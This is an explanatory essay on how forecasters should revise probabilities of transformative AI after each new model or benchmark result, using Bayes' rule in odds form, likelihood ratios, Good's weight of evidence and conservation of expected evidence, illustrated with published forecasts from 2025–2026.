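# Revising the probability of transformative AI after each research finding: method and pitfalls

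## What it means to revise an AI forecast finding by finding

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when, if ever, it will reach some level of ability or impact. The most ambitious target is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Most people who forecast it revise their estimates slightly some weeks after a new model, benchmark score or paper appears. These small revisions can add up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that the community's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a related milestone, on the forecasting platform Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

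Whether a long series of revisions arrives at the probability the evidence supports depends on the size of each revision and on exactly what is being forecast.

### Transformative AI and its stand-ins

Karnofsky (2016) gave "transformative AI" its usual meaning in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, while leading the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways. It could perform all the functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that drives such a transition. It could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half its wages.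 Or it could drive the transition directly, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

Karnofsky admitted that even the detailed version was far from precise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes the same complaint, that it is far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to cause change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Readers also tend to set the bar too low. Those who take the phrase to mean a "fourth industrial revolution" usually have a much smaller change in mind. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than anything around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

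A target this broad is hard to check, and people might agree that it had arrived only years afterwards. So most forecasters use a narrower stand-in. These are the ones that matter here:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, who surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, define it as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
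- Full automation of labour. In the same survey, this means that for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans.
- AGI, which has no fixed meaning. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) worked with a demanding version: a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.
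- Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses this for the point when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put this roughly where a company would rather rely solely on automated researchers than have the best human researchers in the world with no AI.
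- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), also from the AI Futures Project: an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

None of these is transformative AI. An Automated Coder could exist inside one company while economic statistics still looked ordinary. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. On their account, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. Software spreads faster, and very capable AI might speed up its own deployment, so it would be a mistake to assume either the same lag or none.

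Forecasts for different milestones can give very different dates. Grace and colleagues obtained a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour only by 2116. This is strange, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The survey's designers could not explain the gap and suspected that much of it came from the wording. Forecasts that use the same label can also be hard to compare. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for "HLMI" among the people who took its previous survey, but there the term covers only cognitive tasks. It excludes wiring a house, for example, which Grace and colleagues' definition includes. Because the definitions and the respondents both differed, the 17-year gap between 2030 and 2047 is weak evidence about which group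 is more optimistic.

Forecasts can also assume different conditions. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A forecaster who allows for a government slowdown could agree with the group about the technology and still give a later date.

### Three ways to state a forecast

The easiest kind of forecast to reason about gives the probability of transformative AI by a fixed date, because by then it will either have arrived or not. For example, Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

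A median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. If the forecaster thinks the milestone could come soon but could also take many decades, the most likely year falls well before the median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes newspapers for comparing the group's old most likely year with its new medians. The group's forecasts had moved later, but that comparison could not show by how much.

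A full distribution gives a probability for every date, so the other two forms can be derived from it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes close to providing one. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The 2050 date is easy to misread because it applies only if the panel reaches that agreement. If one person held the panel's median views, they would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 80% of 50%, or 40%. Their overall chance would reach 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065.

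The gap between two median dates can also differ from the delay a forecaster expects between the two events. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, has medians about 3.5 years apart for AI that contributes more to AI research than all the humans in the field and for TED-AI. Yet he expects the second milestone to follow the first by only about 1.75 years if the first arrives before 2035. Each step has some chance of taking a very long time, which pushes the later median out. He also thinks the second milestone will follow quickly if the first comes early.

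Even the form of the question affects the answer. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the probability of a milestone by given years, and the other half for the years at which the milestone would reach given probabilities. The first group put an even chance of HLMI 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the survey's combined estimate moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, a dramatic shift by the survey's standards. Changing the question can therefore move a forecast more than a year of news does. A revision is meaningful only if the milestone, the conditions and the form of the question stay the same.

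### Bayes' rule in odds form

A forecaster holds one probability before taking a finding into account, the prior, and another afterwards, the posterior. The terms are relative, since the posterior from one finding serves as the prior for the next. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds: the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. A probability of 30% is odds of 30 to 70, or 3 to 7. The rule is then

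posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how probable the finding is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

To see where this comes from, write H for the claim and E for the finding. The ordinary form of the rule gives

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(not H | E) = P(E | not H) × P(not H) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(E), so the forecaster only has to work out how much more probable the finding was in one case than in the other, not how surprising it was overall.

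Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of transformative AI by 2035, then learns of a finding they would have expected with 60% probability if transformative AI is coming by then and 50% probability if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 60/50, or 1.2. Multiplying the prior odds of 3 to 7 by 1.2 gives 3.6 to 7, which is a probability of 3.6/10.6, or about 34%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 possible futures, 30 contain transformative AI by 2035, and the finding appears in 18 of those and in 35 of the other 70. Transformative AI therefore arrives by 2035 in 18 of the 53 futures with the finding, or about 34%.

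The arithmetic of Bayes' rule is easy. Deciding whether a finding's likelihood ratio is 1.05, 1.2 or 2 is much harder, and the rule does not determine that value.

Davidson applied the rule to a real forecast in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. He estimated the probability of AGI (here, software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more money) from the effort that had gone into AI research and the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. His central estimate was about 8% by 2036, and plausible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18%. He combined several statistical models and reweighted them by how well each had predicted the absence of AGI. If one model gave that absence a probability of 50% and another 25%, the likelihood ratio between them is 2, so equal starting weights become two thirds and one third. Davidson offered the result as a prior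 to update on other evidence, though he noted that it was, strictly speaking, already a posterior.

### Two ways to revise

In step-by-step updating, the forecaster judges how far each new finding should move the current estimate. Greenblatt did this in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering), written in early 2026. He raised his probability that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to perhaps 26%. Successive models had beaten his expectations, he had seen AI systems complete software projects that would take people months or years, and he expected a large increase in training compute. But he thought the systems' judgement was still poor and improving more slowly than their other skills. He weighed these considerations in his head, without a formula, and warned that his numbers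 were unstable enough to have moved in the previous week merely because he had thought about them more. His revision roughly doubled the odds, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2 for all the evidence together, roughly what four independent findings with ratios of 1.2 each would produce.

In trend-based updating, the forecaster adds the new data point to a series, refits the trend, and derives a new forecast from it. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) illustrates this method. The group's model relied on the time horizon, the evaluation organisation METR's measure of the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The group adopted a revised version of METR's data, added three newly tested models, and reassessed how fast the horizon was doubling. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, shortened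 his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The practices overlap more than this suggests. In the same update, Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because one new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That is a step-by-step judgement inside a trend model, and it accounts for some of the change in his median. The trend model lets readers see which number he changed and try a different one.

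### Why people update step by step

Forecasters revise finding by finding partly because the evidence arrives that way. Between November 17 and December 11, 2025, four leading AI companies each released a major new model, and anyone following the field had to decide what each release meant. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, moved his expectation for AI that can fully improve itself from 2028 to 2027. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) traces the change partly to a new benchmark of research judgement and partly to recent AI results in mathematics. Sometimes a single result can prompt a public revision. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Kokotajlo had previously given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. After the report, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo,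 all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance for 2027 below 50%. He also thought many of the people now revising should have done so months earlier, on evidence they already had.

A forecaster who would rather rely on a model has to choose one, and there is no agreed choice. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project was running three versions of its own model, which estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive from time horizons, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from AI companies' revenue. Each forecaster in the group weighted the three differently. The versions gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but critics reject the underlying data. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time-horizon trends badly overstate what AI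 can do in real work, and cites figures from inside OpenAI and Google that show much shorter horizons. A forecaster who finds both sides partly convincing still has to use judgement.

Forecasters of transformative AI also get little feedback from outcomes. A weather forecaster who overreacts to each new reading finds out within days. Someone who raises their probability of transformative AI by 2035 from 30% to 34% may have to wait until 2035 to check the change, and even then will learn very little. If it has arrived by then, the outcome favours the 34% forecast over the 30% one by a ratio of only 34 to 30. Sarma and colleagues list the absence of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

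Short-range questions resolve sooner, but so far they have provided little evidence about whose long-range forecasts are better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025 about equally well, and the second group's slight edge was not statistically significant. The year's results therefore gave a likelihood ratio close to 1 on which group has the better long-range forecast.

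## How much one finding should move the estimate

The likelihood ratio compares how probable a finding was if transformative AI comes soon with how probable it was if transformative AI comes late. Forecasters who see an impressive result tend to focus on the first probability. For most AI news, both probabilities are high, so the estimate should move only a little.

Suppose a new model completes a hard set of research tasks. A forecaster would have given this a 90% chance if transformative AI arrives by 2035 and a 75% chance if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 90/75, or 1.2, so the estimate rises from 30% to 34%. The probabilities in the earlier example, 60% and 50%, had the same ratio, so they gave the same answer.

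The two examples differ in how far the estimate falls if the result fails to appear. With success probabilities of 90% and 75%, a failure has probability 10% in the early world and 25% in the late one, a ratio of 0.4. Odds of 3 to 7 become 1.2 to 7, and the estimate falls to about 15%. With 60% and 50%, the ratio for a failure is 0.8, and the estimate falls only to about 26%. The forecaster who was fairly sure of success therefore had 4 points to gain and 15 to lose. (Weighted by their probabilities, the 34% and the 15% average out to the original 30%.) Anyone who adds the 4 points after each success must also make the larger cut after a failure, which is easy to forget because failures are rarely reported.

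### Why late worlds also produce impressive results

"Not by 2035" covers many different futures. If transformative AI arrives in 2037, AI news in 2026 looks much as it would if the date were 2034. The 0.75 is an average over all these futures, and those in which transformative AI arrives soon after 2035 bring the ratio closer to 1. For instance, suppose 40% of the "not by 2035" probability falls in the fifteen years after 2035, where the result is just as likely as if transformative AI arrives by 2035 (0.9), and 60% falls later or never, where the result has a probability of 0.65. The average is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.75.

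A result can also be more likely in the late world than anyone realised beforehand. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, gives chess as an example. People once assumed that a machine would have to master thinking to play chess, since the only known chess players were people. Then programmers built good chess programs by methods that had little to do with general intelligence. Anyone who had treated machine chess as strong evidence for imminent AGI had greatly underestimated how likely machine chess was in the late world, because they had not imagined that narrow methods could produce it. The essay makes the same point about GPT-4 and the Advanced Placement biology exam, which the model could apparently pass by combining shallow reasoning with enormous knowledge.

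This argument lowers the ratio, but not to 1. The essay also suggested that language models were completing many examples of one kind of task, which a person can finish in minutes without context or revision, and that scaling was unlikely to get them much further. By early 2026 AI systems were completing the months-long software projects that helped to shorten Greenblatt's timelines, which would have badly surprised anyone who had dismissed every earlier success as narrow.

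Strong evidence is a result that would be rare in a world where transformative AI arrives late. In a post on the reading list of 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Greenblatt says he would radically shorten his timelines if Anthropic's Mythos model had really made the company's employees four times as productive. Such a gain is a candidate for strong evidence because it is hard to think of a narrow trick that would quadruple the output of a whole research company.

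### Two meanings of "weight of evidence"

The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, defined the weight that evidence E gives to a claim H as the logarithm of what he called the Bayes factor. In simple cases such as the running example, this factor is just the likelihood ratio:

W(H : E) = log₁₀ [ P(E | H) / P(E | not H) ]

The weight of evidence is measured in bans, a unit Alan Turing named. A deciban is a tenth of a ban, so a ratio of 1.2 weighs 10 × log₁₀ 1.2, or about 0.8 decibans. The failure's ratio of 0.4 weighs about −4 decibans. Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so the log odds after a finding equal the log odds before it plus the weight of the evidence. A probability of 30% has log odds of −3.7 decibans, and adding 0.8 gives −2.9, or 34%.

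I. J. Good thought a deciban, a ratio of about 5/4, was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can perceive. He offered this as an analogy with the decibel in hearing, without measurements. If he was right, the finding in the running example is slightly too weak to perceive, and a forecaster strongly moved by it is probably reacting to something else.

Turing also found a property that works as a check on a forecaster's numbers: the expected factor in favour of a false claim is exactly 1. In the running example, if transformative AI is not coming by 2035, the forecaster has a 75% chance of seeing a factor of 1.2 and a 25% chance of seeing 0.4, and 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1. Someone who says that success would have a ratio of 1.2 and failure a ratio of 0.9 has made a mistake, since no average of those two numbers can equal 1 unless failure was more likely than success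 in the late world. (It would need a probability of two thirds.)

John Maynard Keynes used "weight" differently in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), to mean the amount of evidence behind a probability. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds to Keynes's weight. Good disliked the concept and compared it to weighing the documents on which the evidence is printed. Keynes himself was unsure how much the concept mattered.

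Two forecasters can both say 30% and yet be right to respond differently to the same finding, because one may already hold more evidence than the other. Suppose two people each give a 30% chance that the next ball drawn from an urn will be red. One person's estimate rests on evidence equivalent to ten draws, three of them red, and the other's on evidence equivalent to a thousand draws, 300 of them red. Then someone draws a red ball and puts it back. For the next draw, the first person should now give red a 4/11 chance, or 36%, and the second 301/1001, barely above 30%. The same red ball had a likelihood ratio of 1.33 for the first person and 1.003 for the second.

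Forecasts of transformative AI are often like an estimate based on only ten draws, which one more draw can change considerably. Davidson's estimate varied widely with his inputs, so a finding that bore directly on those inputs should have moved it a good deal. A forecaster who has already accounted for years of benchmark results has less reason to revise an estimate after another one.

### Why adding percentage points goes wrong

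How many percentage points a finding with a fixed likelihood ratio changes the estimate by depends on the starting estimate. Yet forecasters often describe revisions as a set number of points, such as adding four for one model and subtracting two for a disappointing one.

| Estimate before | Estimate after a finding with ratio 1.2 | Ratio needed to add 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.9% | 1.88 |
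| 30% | 34.0% | 1.20 |
| 50% | 54.5% | 1.17 |
| 90% | 91.5% | 1.74 |
| 95% | 95.8% | 5.21 |

The evidence needed to raise a probability by a given number of percentage points depends on the starting probability. Going from 90% to 94% takes three times as many decibans as going from 30% to 34%. Good made the general point against the philosopher Paul Horwich, who had suggested measuring support by the difference between the probabilities before and after the evidence. By that measure, moving from 1/2 to 3/4 counts the same as moving from 3/4 to certainty, which needs infinitely strong evidence, or from 0.9 to 1.15, which is impossible. Someone who starts at 30% and adds four points for each good result would pass 100% at the eighteenth result.

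Moving the estimate by a fixed four points after each finding does little harm between about 30% and 70%, because a move of that size always requires a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in that range. It causes problems near 0% and 100%, where the same move requires much stronger evidence and where forecasts of near-term milestones often fall.

### Results that forecasters already expected

If a result had a 95% chance of happening even if transformative AI arrives late, its likelihood ratio cannot be higher than 1/0.95, or about 1.05. That would raise an estimate of 30% to about 31% at most. A model that matches a trend the forecaster already believed in should therefore barely move the estimate, and one that falls short of expectations can justify a later date even if it sets a record.

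Greenblatt's reaction to GPT-5 in August 2025 is a good example, and Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains his reasoning. At the start of 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and about 50% by the start of 2033. He also took seriously some arguments that 2025 would bring very fast progress. If they were right, he thought, the 50% time horizon on METR's tasks might reach eight hours by August.

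AI companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but no very large jump in capabilities followed. Progress was still fast by historical standards. The time horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically, though the data were also consistent with a one-time gain when OpenAI released its o3 model, followed by ordinary progress.

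Greenblatt expected the length of tasks that AI systems can complete to double about every 170 days. At that rate, they would take four years to reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks. Reaching that level by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, which he gave about a 25% chance. Even then, he expected fully automated research engineering to take substantially more than another year, and the rest of AI research perhaps 3 to 18 months after that. Because this left little time before 2029, he cut his probability that AI research would be fully automated by then from 25% to about 15%, and his probability for 2033 from 50% to 45%.

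The odds fell by a factor of about 0.53 for 2029 and about 0.82 for 2033. The first cut is twice as large as the second in percentage points and about three times as large in decibans (−2.8 against −0.9). The difference makes sense because the year's evidence had ruled out some of the fastest scenarios while making him more confident that a fairly fast trend would continue. He thought there was a reasonable case that this added confidence should have raised his estimate for 2033, but judged that it did not outweigh the loss of the fastest scenarios.

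Others could rightly have moved their estimates the opposite way on the same data. In a hypothetical example, progress in 2025 could have surged, stayed on trend or stalled, and a year like the actual one had a 60% chance if progress was on trend and a 20% chance in each of the other cases. The chance of full automation by 2029 is 50% after a surge, 10% on trend and zero after a stall. A forecaster who began with 40% on a surge, 50% on the trend and 10% on a stall should lower their estimate of full automation by 2029 from 25% to 17.5%. Another, who ruled out a surge and put 40% on the trend and 60% on a stall, should raise theirs from 4% to nearly 7%. Whether GPT-5 was good or bad news for short timelines therefore depends on what the forecaster expected beforehand.

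A reader of the post asked Greenblatt why he wasn't over-updating on one release. OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap to run, in which case an unspectacular model was likely however close transformative AI was. This is a good objection to a large revision based on GPT-5 alone, but it applies less to Greenblatt's, which drew mostly on eight months of progress across the field. He was similarly cautious about revising in the other direction. In early 2026 he wrote for Redwood Research that two models well above his expectations were not much of an update by themselves, since some models will be large jumps. He made his large revision only when their successors and other evidence pointed the same way.

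### Results that point different ways

In November 2026, Epoch AI had two measures of the same models that seemed to conflict. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and gives more weight to success on harder ones. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

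The 17-point gap is the most eye-catching number, but it is nearly irrelevant to a forecast of transformative AI. It helps show which model is better at Epoch's work, and whether transformative AI arrives by 2035 hardly depends on that. Other tests also rank the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but found it bad at software engineering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work.

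The finding that no model met the staff standard is more relevant, but its weight depends heavily on the milestone. Even if transformative AI arrives in 2033, it would not be surprising for models in late 2026 to fall short of a good research employee. A forecaster might put the probability of that finding at 0.90 if transformative AI comes by 2035 and 0.97 if it does not, which would lower an estimate of 30% to between 28% and 29%. The same finding is much stronger evidence against a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. With probabilities of 0.60 if that milestone is met and 0.95 if it is not, the finding would lower an estimate of 50% to 39%. These likelihoods are only illustrative.

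When one result is encouraging and another discouraging, Good's advice on judging evidence suggests assessing each result given the ones already counted, then checking the product of their likelihood ratios against a direct judgement of all the evidence. This is better than calling it a draw or keeping only the result the forecaster prefers. Suppose a high index score has a ratio of 1.2, and falling short of the staff standard *given that score* has a ratio of 0.93. Together they have a ratio of about 1.1, which raises an estimate of 30% to 32%. The forecaster can then ask whether 32% seems right for someone who learned both facts at once.

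The work tasks should also change how forecasters read future index records. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* described an earlier trial on three tasks from the organisation's work, and argued for hand-graded tests partly because the benchmarks all seemed to be running into the same bottlenecks. If models can top the index while producing work that a research group would not accept from its staff, the next index record is more likely in the late world than forecasters had thought, so its likelihood ratio is closer to 1.

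Even a forecaster with the right view should expect some findings to conflict with it. *Update Yourself Incrementally*, from Read the Sequences, uses the example of a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. One toss in twenty will look like evidence against the true hypothesis, and the right response is to lower confidence in it slightly and wait for more evidence. Weak evidence points the wrong way much more often. Good shows that if weights of evidence follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of their mean. So if findings favour the truth by one deciban on average, more than a third will point the wrong way.

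### Findings one hears of because they are striking

Most forecasters hear about whatever results other people thought were worth passing on, rather than choosing a test in advance and waiting for its result. Their evidence is therefore that someone reported some striking result, which is usually much more probable than the particular result they heard about.

Suppose AI companies and researchers try twenty hard tests with independent results, and each test has a 20% chance of a striking success in the early world and a 10% chance in the late one. A success on a test that the forecaster picked beforehand has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises a 30% estimate to 46%. But if the forecaster learns only that at least one of the twenty succeeded, the probability of that is 99% in the early world (1 − 0.8²⁰) and 88% in the late one (1 − 0.9²⁰). The ratio is then about 1.13, which raises 30% to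 less than 33%. The full count would be much more informative, since four successes in twenty have a ratio of 2.4 and two have a ratio of 0.48. When a forecaster hears only about two successes, the full results may therefore favor a later date.

Company announcements are an obvious place to expect selective evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, called OpenAI's launch graphs "somewhat selected", as such graphs always are, and noted that OpenAI had put the most extreme one first. That graph made Fable look very expensive, apparently by showing it at its maximum setting. Independent reviewers select too. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the writer of the newsletter One Useful Thing asked the model to make the most impressive thing he could share with readers at launch. The video it made in one attempt is evidence of the best the model can do, but weak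 evidence of its ordinary performance. The post explored ordinary performance separately with a range of harder tasks and concluded that the model was "almost" AGI.

Selection also makes AI look less capable, because embarrassing failures spread quickly too. Whether a result is a success or a failure, the forecaster needs some idea of how many other results could have reached them.

### Can anyone state these likelihoods?

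The numbers 0.9 and 0.75 seem too precise, because they aren't based on observed frequencies of benchmark scores across many cases of transformative AI being developed. The statistician Herman Rubin raised a similar problem in the published discussion of Good's survey. He said there was no conceivable way he could state his own prior or posterior probabilities, even for Good's example of an urn holding 100 black and white balls. He also objected that the probability of the evidence is not well defined when a hypothesis covers many possibilities, as "not by 2035" does.

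Good answered that "sharp" Bayesian statistics, which he had adopted for simplicity, just assumes an exact value. In the urn example he had suggested a weighted average over the possibilities, but that only shifts the difficulty to choosing the weights. Two of his other views support a better reply. He considered probabilities with upper and lower values more fundamental than exact ones, and he thought the ratio of two probabilities easier to judge than the probabilities themselves. The exact pattern of tasks a model passed and failed was extremely improbable in any world, but a forecaster can still have a view on whether it was about equally improbable in both worlds.

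Rough bounds are enough to rule out many revisions. Suppose a forecaster gives a result a probability between 0.8 and 0.95 in the early world and between 0.6 and 0.85 in the late one. The ratio of the two then lies between 0.94 and 1.58, so an estimate of 30% should end up between 29% and 40%. These bounds leave even the direction of the change uncertain, but they rule out a jump to 60%. That jump would need a ratio of 3.5, and since no probability exceeds 1, the result would need to have had a probability below 0.29 in the late world, far less than the forecaster's lower bound of 0.6.

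Precise estimates can be useful even when the likelihoods behind them are imprecise. Greenblatt defended the precision of his unstable early 2026 forecasts in the Redwood Research post by saying he expected to do slightly worse if he had to round to the nearest 5% or 10%.

Bounds on the ratio help much less over a long series of findings. If ten independent findings each have a ratio between 0.94 and 1.58, a forecaster who starts at 30% could defend any final estimate from 19% to 98%. Each step would look reasonable, but a slight tendency to choose ratios from the upper end would determine the final estimate.

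## What a coherent series of revisions looks like

A forecaster can defend many different likelihood ratios for a single finding, but the resulting estimates must still be consistent with one another. Outsiders can partly check this consistency from the estimates alone.

### Today's probability is the average of later ones

In the running example, a forecaster who gives transformative AI by 2035 a 30% chance moves to 34.0% if a new model succeeds at a hard set of research tasks and to 14.6% if it fails. With success probabilities of 90% and 75% in the early and late worlds, the overall chance of success is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.75, or 79.5%. The average of the two later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, comes back to the starting point:

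0.795 × 34.0% + 0.205 × 14.6% = 30%

This works for any numbers. With H for the claim and E for the finding, as before:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The first line splits the futures in which the claim is true into those where the finding appears and those where it doesn't. In the example, 30 of 100 possible futures contain transformative AI by 2035, 27 with a success and 3 with a failure. The second line rewrites each term using the definition of conditional probability. The rule's name comes from Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), but the result is older. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, from Bayesian Spectacles, cites a 1983 paper by Goldstein for it.

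The rule applies after every later finding too, so today's probability must equal the probability the forecaster expects, on average, to hold at any later time. Mathematicians call a series whose expected next value equals its present value a martingale.

In a coherent series of revisions, a finding can count in favour of a claim only if its absence would count against it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote in 1631 that their accusers took both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt. A forecaster makes the same mistake if they treat a record score as a sign that transformative AI is near and a disappointing score as a sign that companies are hiding their best models.

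Under the rule, a rational forecaster can't expect their probability to be higher *on average* after the next revision, but they may be able to predict the revision's direction. The forecaster in the running example knows they have a 79.5% chance of revising upward next time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), which charts the published dates of well-known forecasters, repeats the common mistake that a rational forecaster can't predict the direction of their next revision.

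### Predictable revisions and their limits

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has worked for Open Philanthropy, used the rule in a 2023 essay to examine why people worry more about AI each time a better model appears. He estimates the probability of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, not of transformative AI, but the arithmetic is the same for any claim.

Suppose someone is 80% sure that the next major model will be alarmingly capable. They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. They will probably revise upward after the release, and they can say so beforehand without needing to change today's estimate, because an 80% chance of rising 8 points balances a 20% chance of falling 32.

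Carlsmith suspects that many people never do this sum. If asked today, they might say 18%, because they imagine that an alarming model would take them only to 20%. Then the model arrives and they find themselves at 50%. Such a person could lose money predictably. Today they would agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, on the condition that the sale happens only if the model turns out to be alarming. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 at that point. When the time comes, they value it at $50. (Carlsmith sets aside the difficulty of collecting on a bet about catastrophe.)

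He had made a version of this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. This implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI was built. He soon realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that once he saw the actual systems.

Conservation of expected evidence also limits the chance a forecaster can give to a large rise in their own probability. They should never give more than a 50% chance that it will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will ever rise tenfold. The limit for a rise by a factor of *x* is 1/*x*. Suppose a forecaster at 30% thought they had a 60% chance of later reaching 60%. Those futures would contribute 36 percentage points to the average of their later probabilities, which has to be 30%, and no other future can contribute less than zero.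 The limit applies to reaching 60% at any time, not only on a particular date, because the forecaster could decide in advance to stop revising as soon as they reached 60%, and the average would still have to be 30%.

A probability that starts at 30% has at most a one-half chance of ever reaching 60%, and at most a one-third chance of ever reaching 90%. Falls are much less restricted. The chance of a fall to 15% can be as high as 70/85, or 82%, because such a fall is a rise from 70% to 85% in the probability that the claim is false.

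The limits matter most for people with very low estimates. Carlsmith imagines someone who puts the probability of catastrophe below one in a thousand because no leading journal has published the argument for it. If they see a 10% chance that such a paper will appear within ten years, and it would raise their estimate above 1%, then their present estimate is too low. Similarly, someone who gives transformative AI by 2035 a 1% chance but would jump to 20% after one more impressive model must, to be consistent, think that model has less than a 5% chance of appearing.

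The limits also restrict swings back and forth. A coherent forecaster at 20% can give at most a two-thirds chance of rising to 30% and, once there, at most a seven-eighths chance of falling back to 20%. At the start, the forecaster should therefore give less than a half-percent chance of making that round trip ten times in a row. Someone who expects to alternate for years between 30% in optimistic weeks and 20% in pessimistic ones is letting mood, as well as evidence, affect the estimate.

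When a forecaster breaks one of these limits, the arithmetic doesn't show which estimate was wrong. Carlsmith more than doubled his 5% estimate soon after publishing it, though he should have thought such a change less than 50% likely. Perhaps the evidence was surprising, but he allows that he may have been wrong before. He advises forecasters to admit such mistakes and move to the better number, even if the jump makes their earlier self look like a bad Bayesian. This seems right, because few people who state a probability have worked out how likely they are to revise it by a given amount, so they shouldn't hold back a well-founded revision just to appear consistent.

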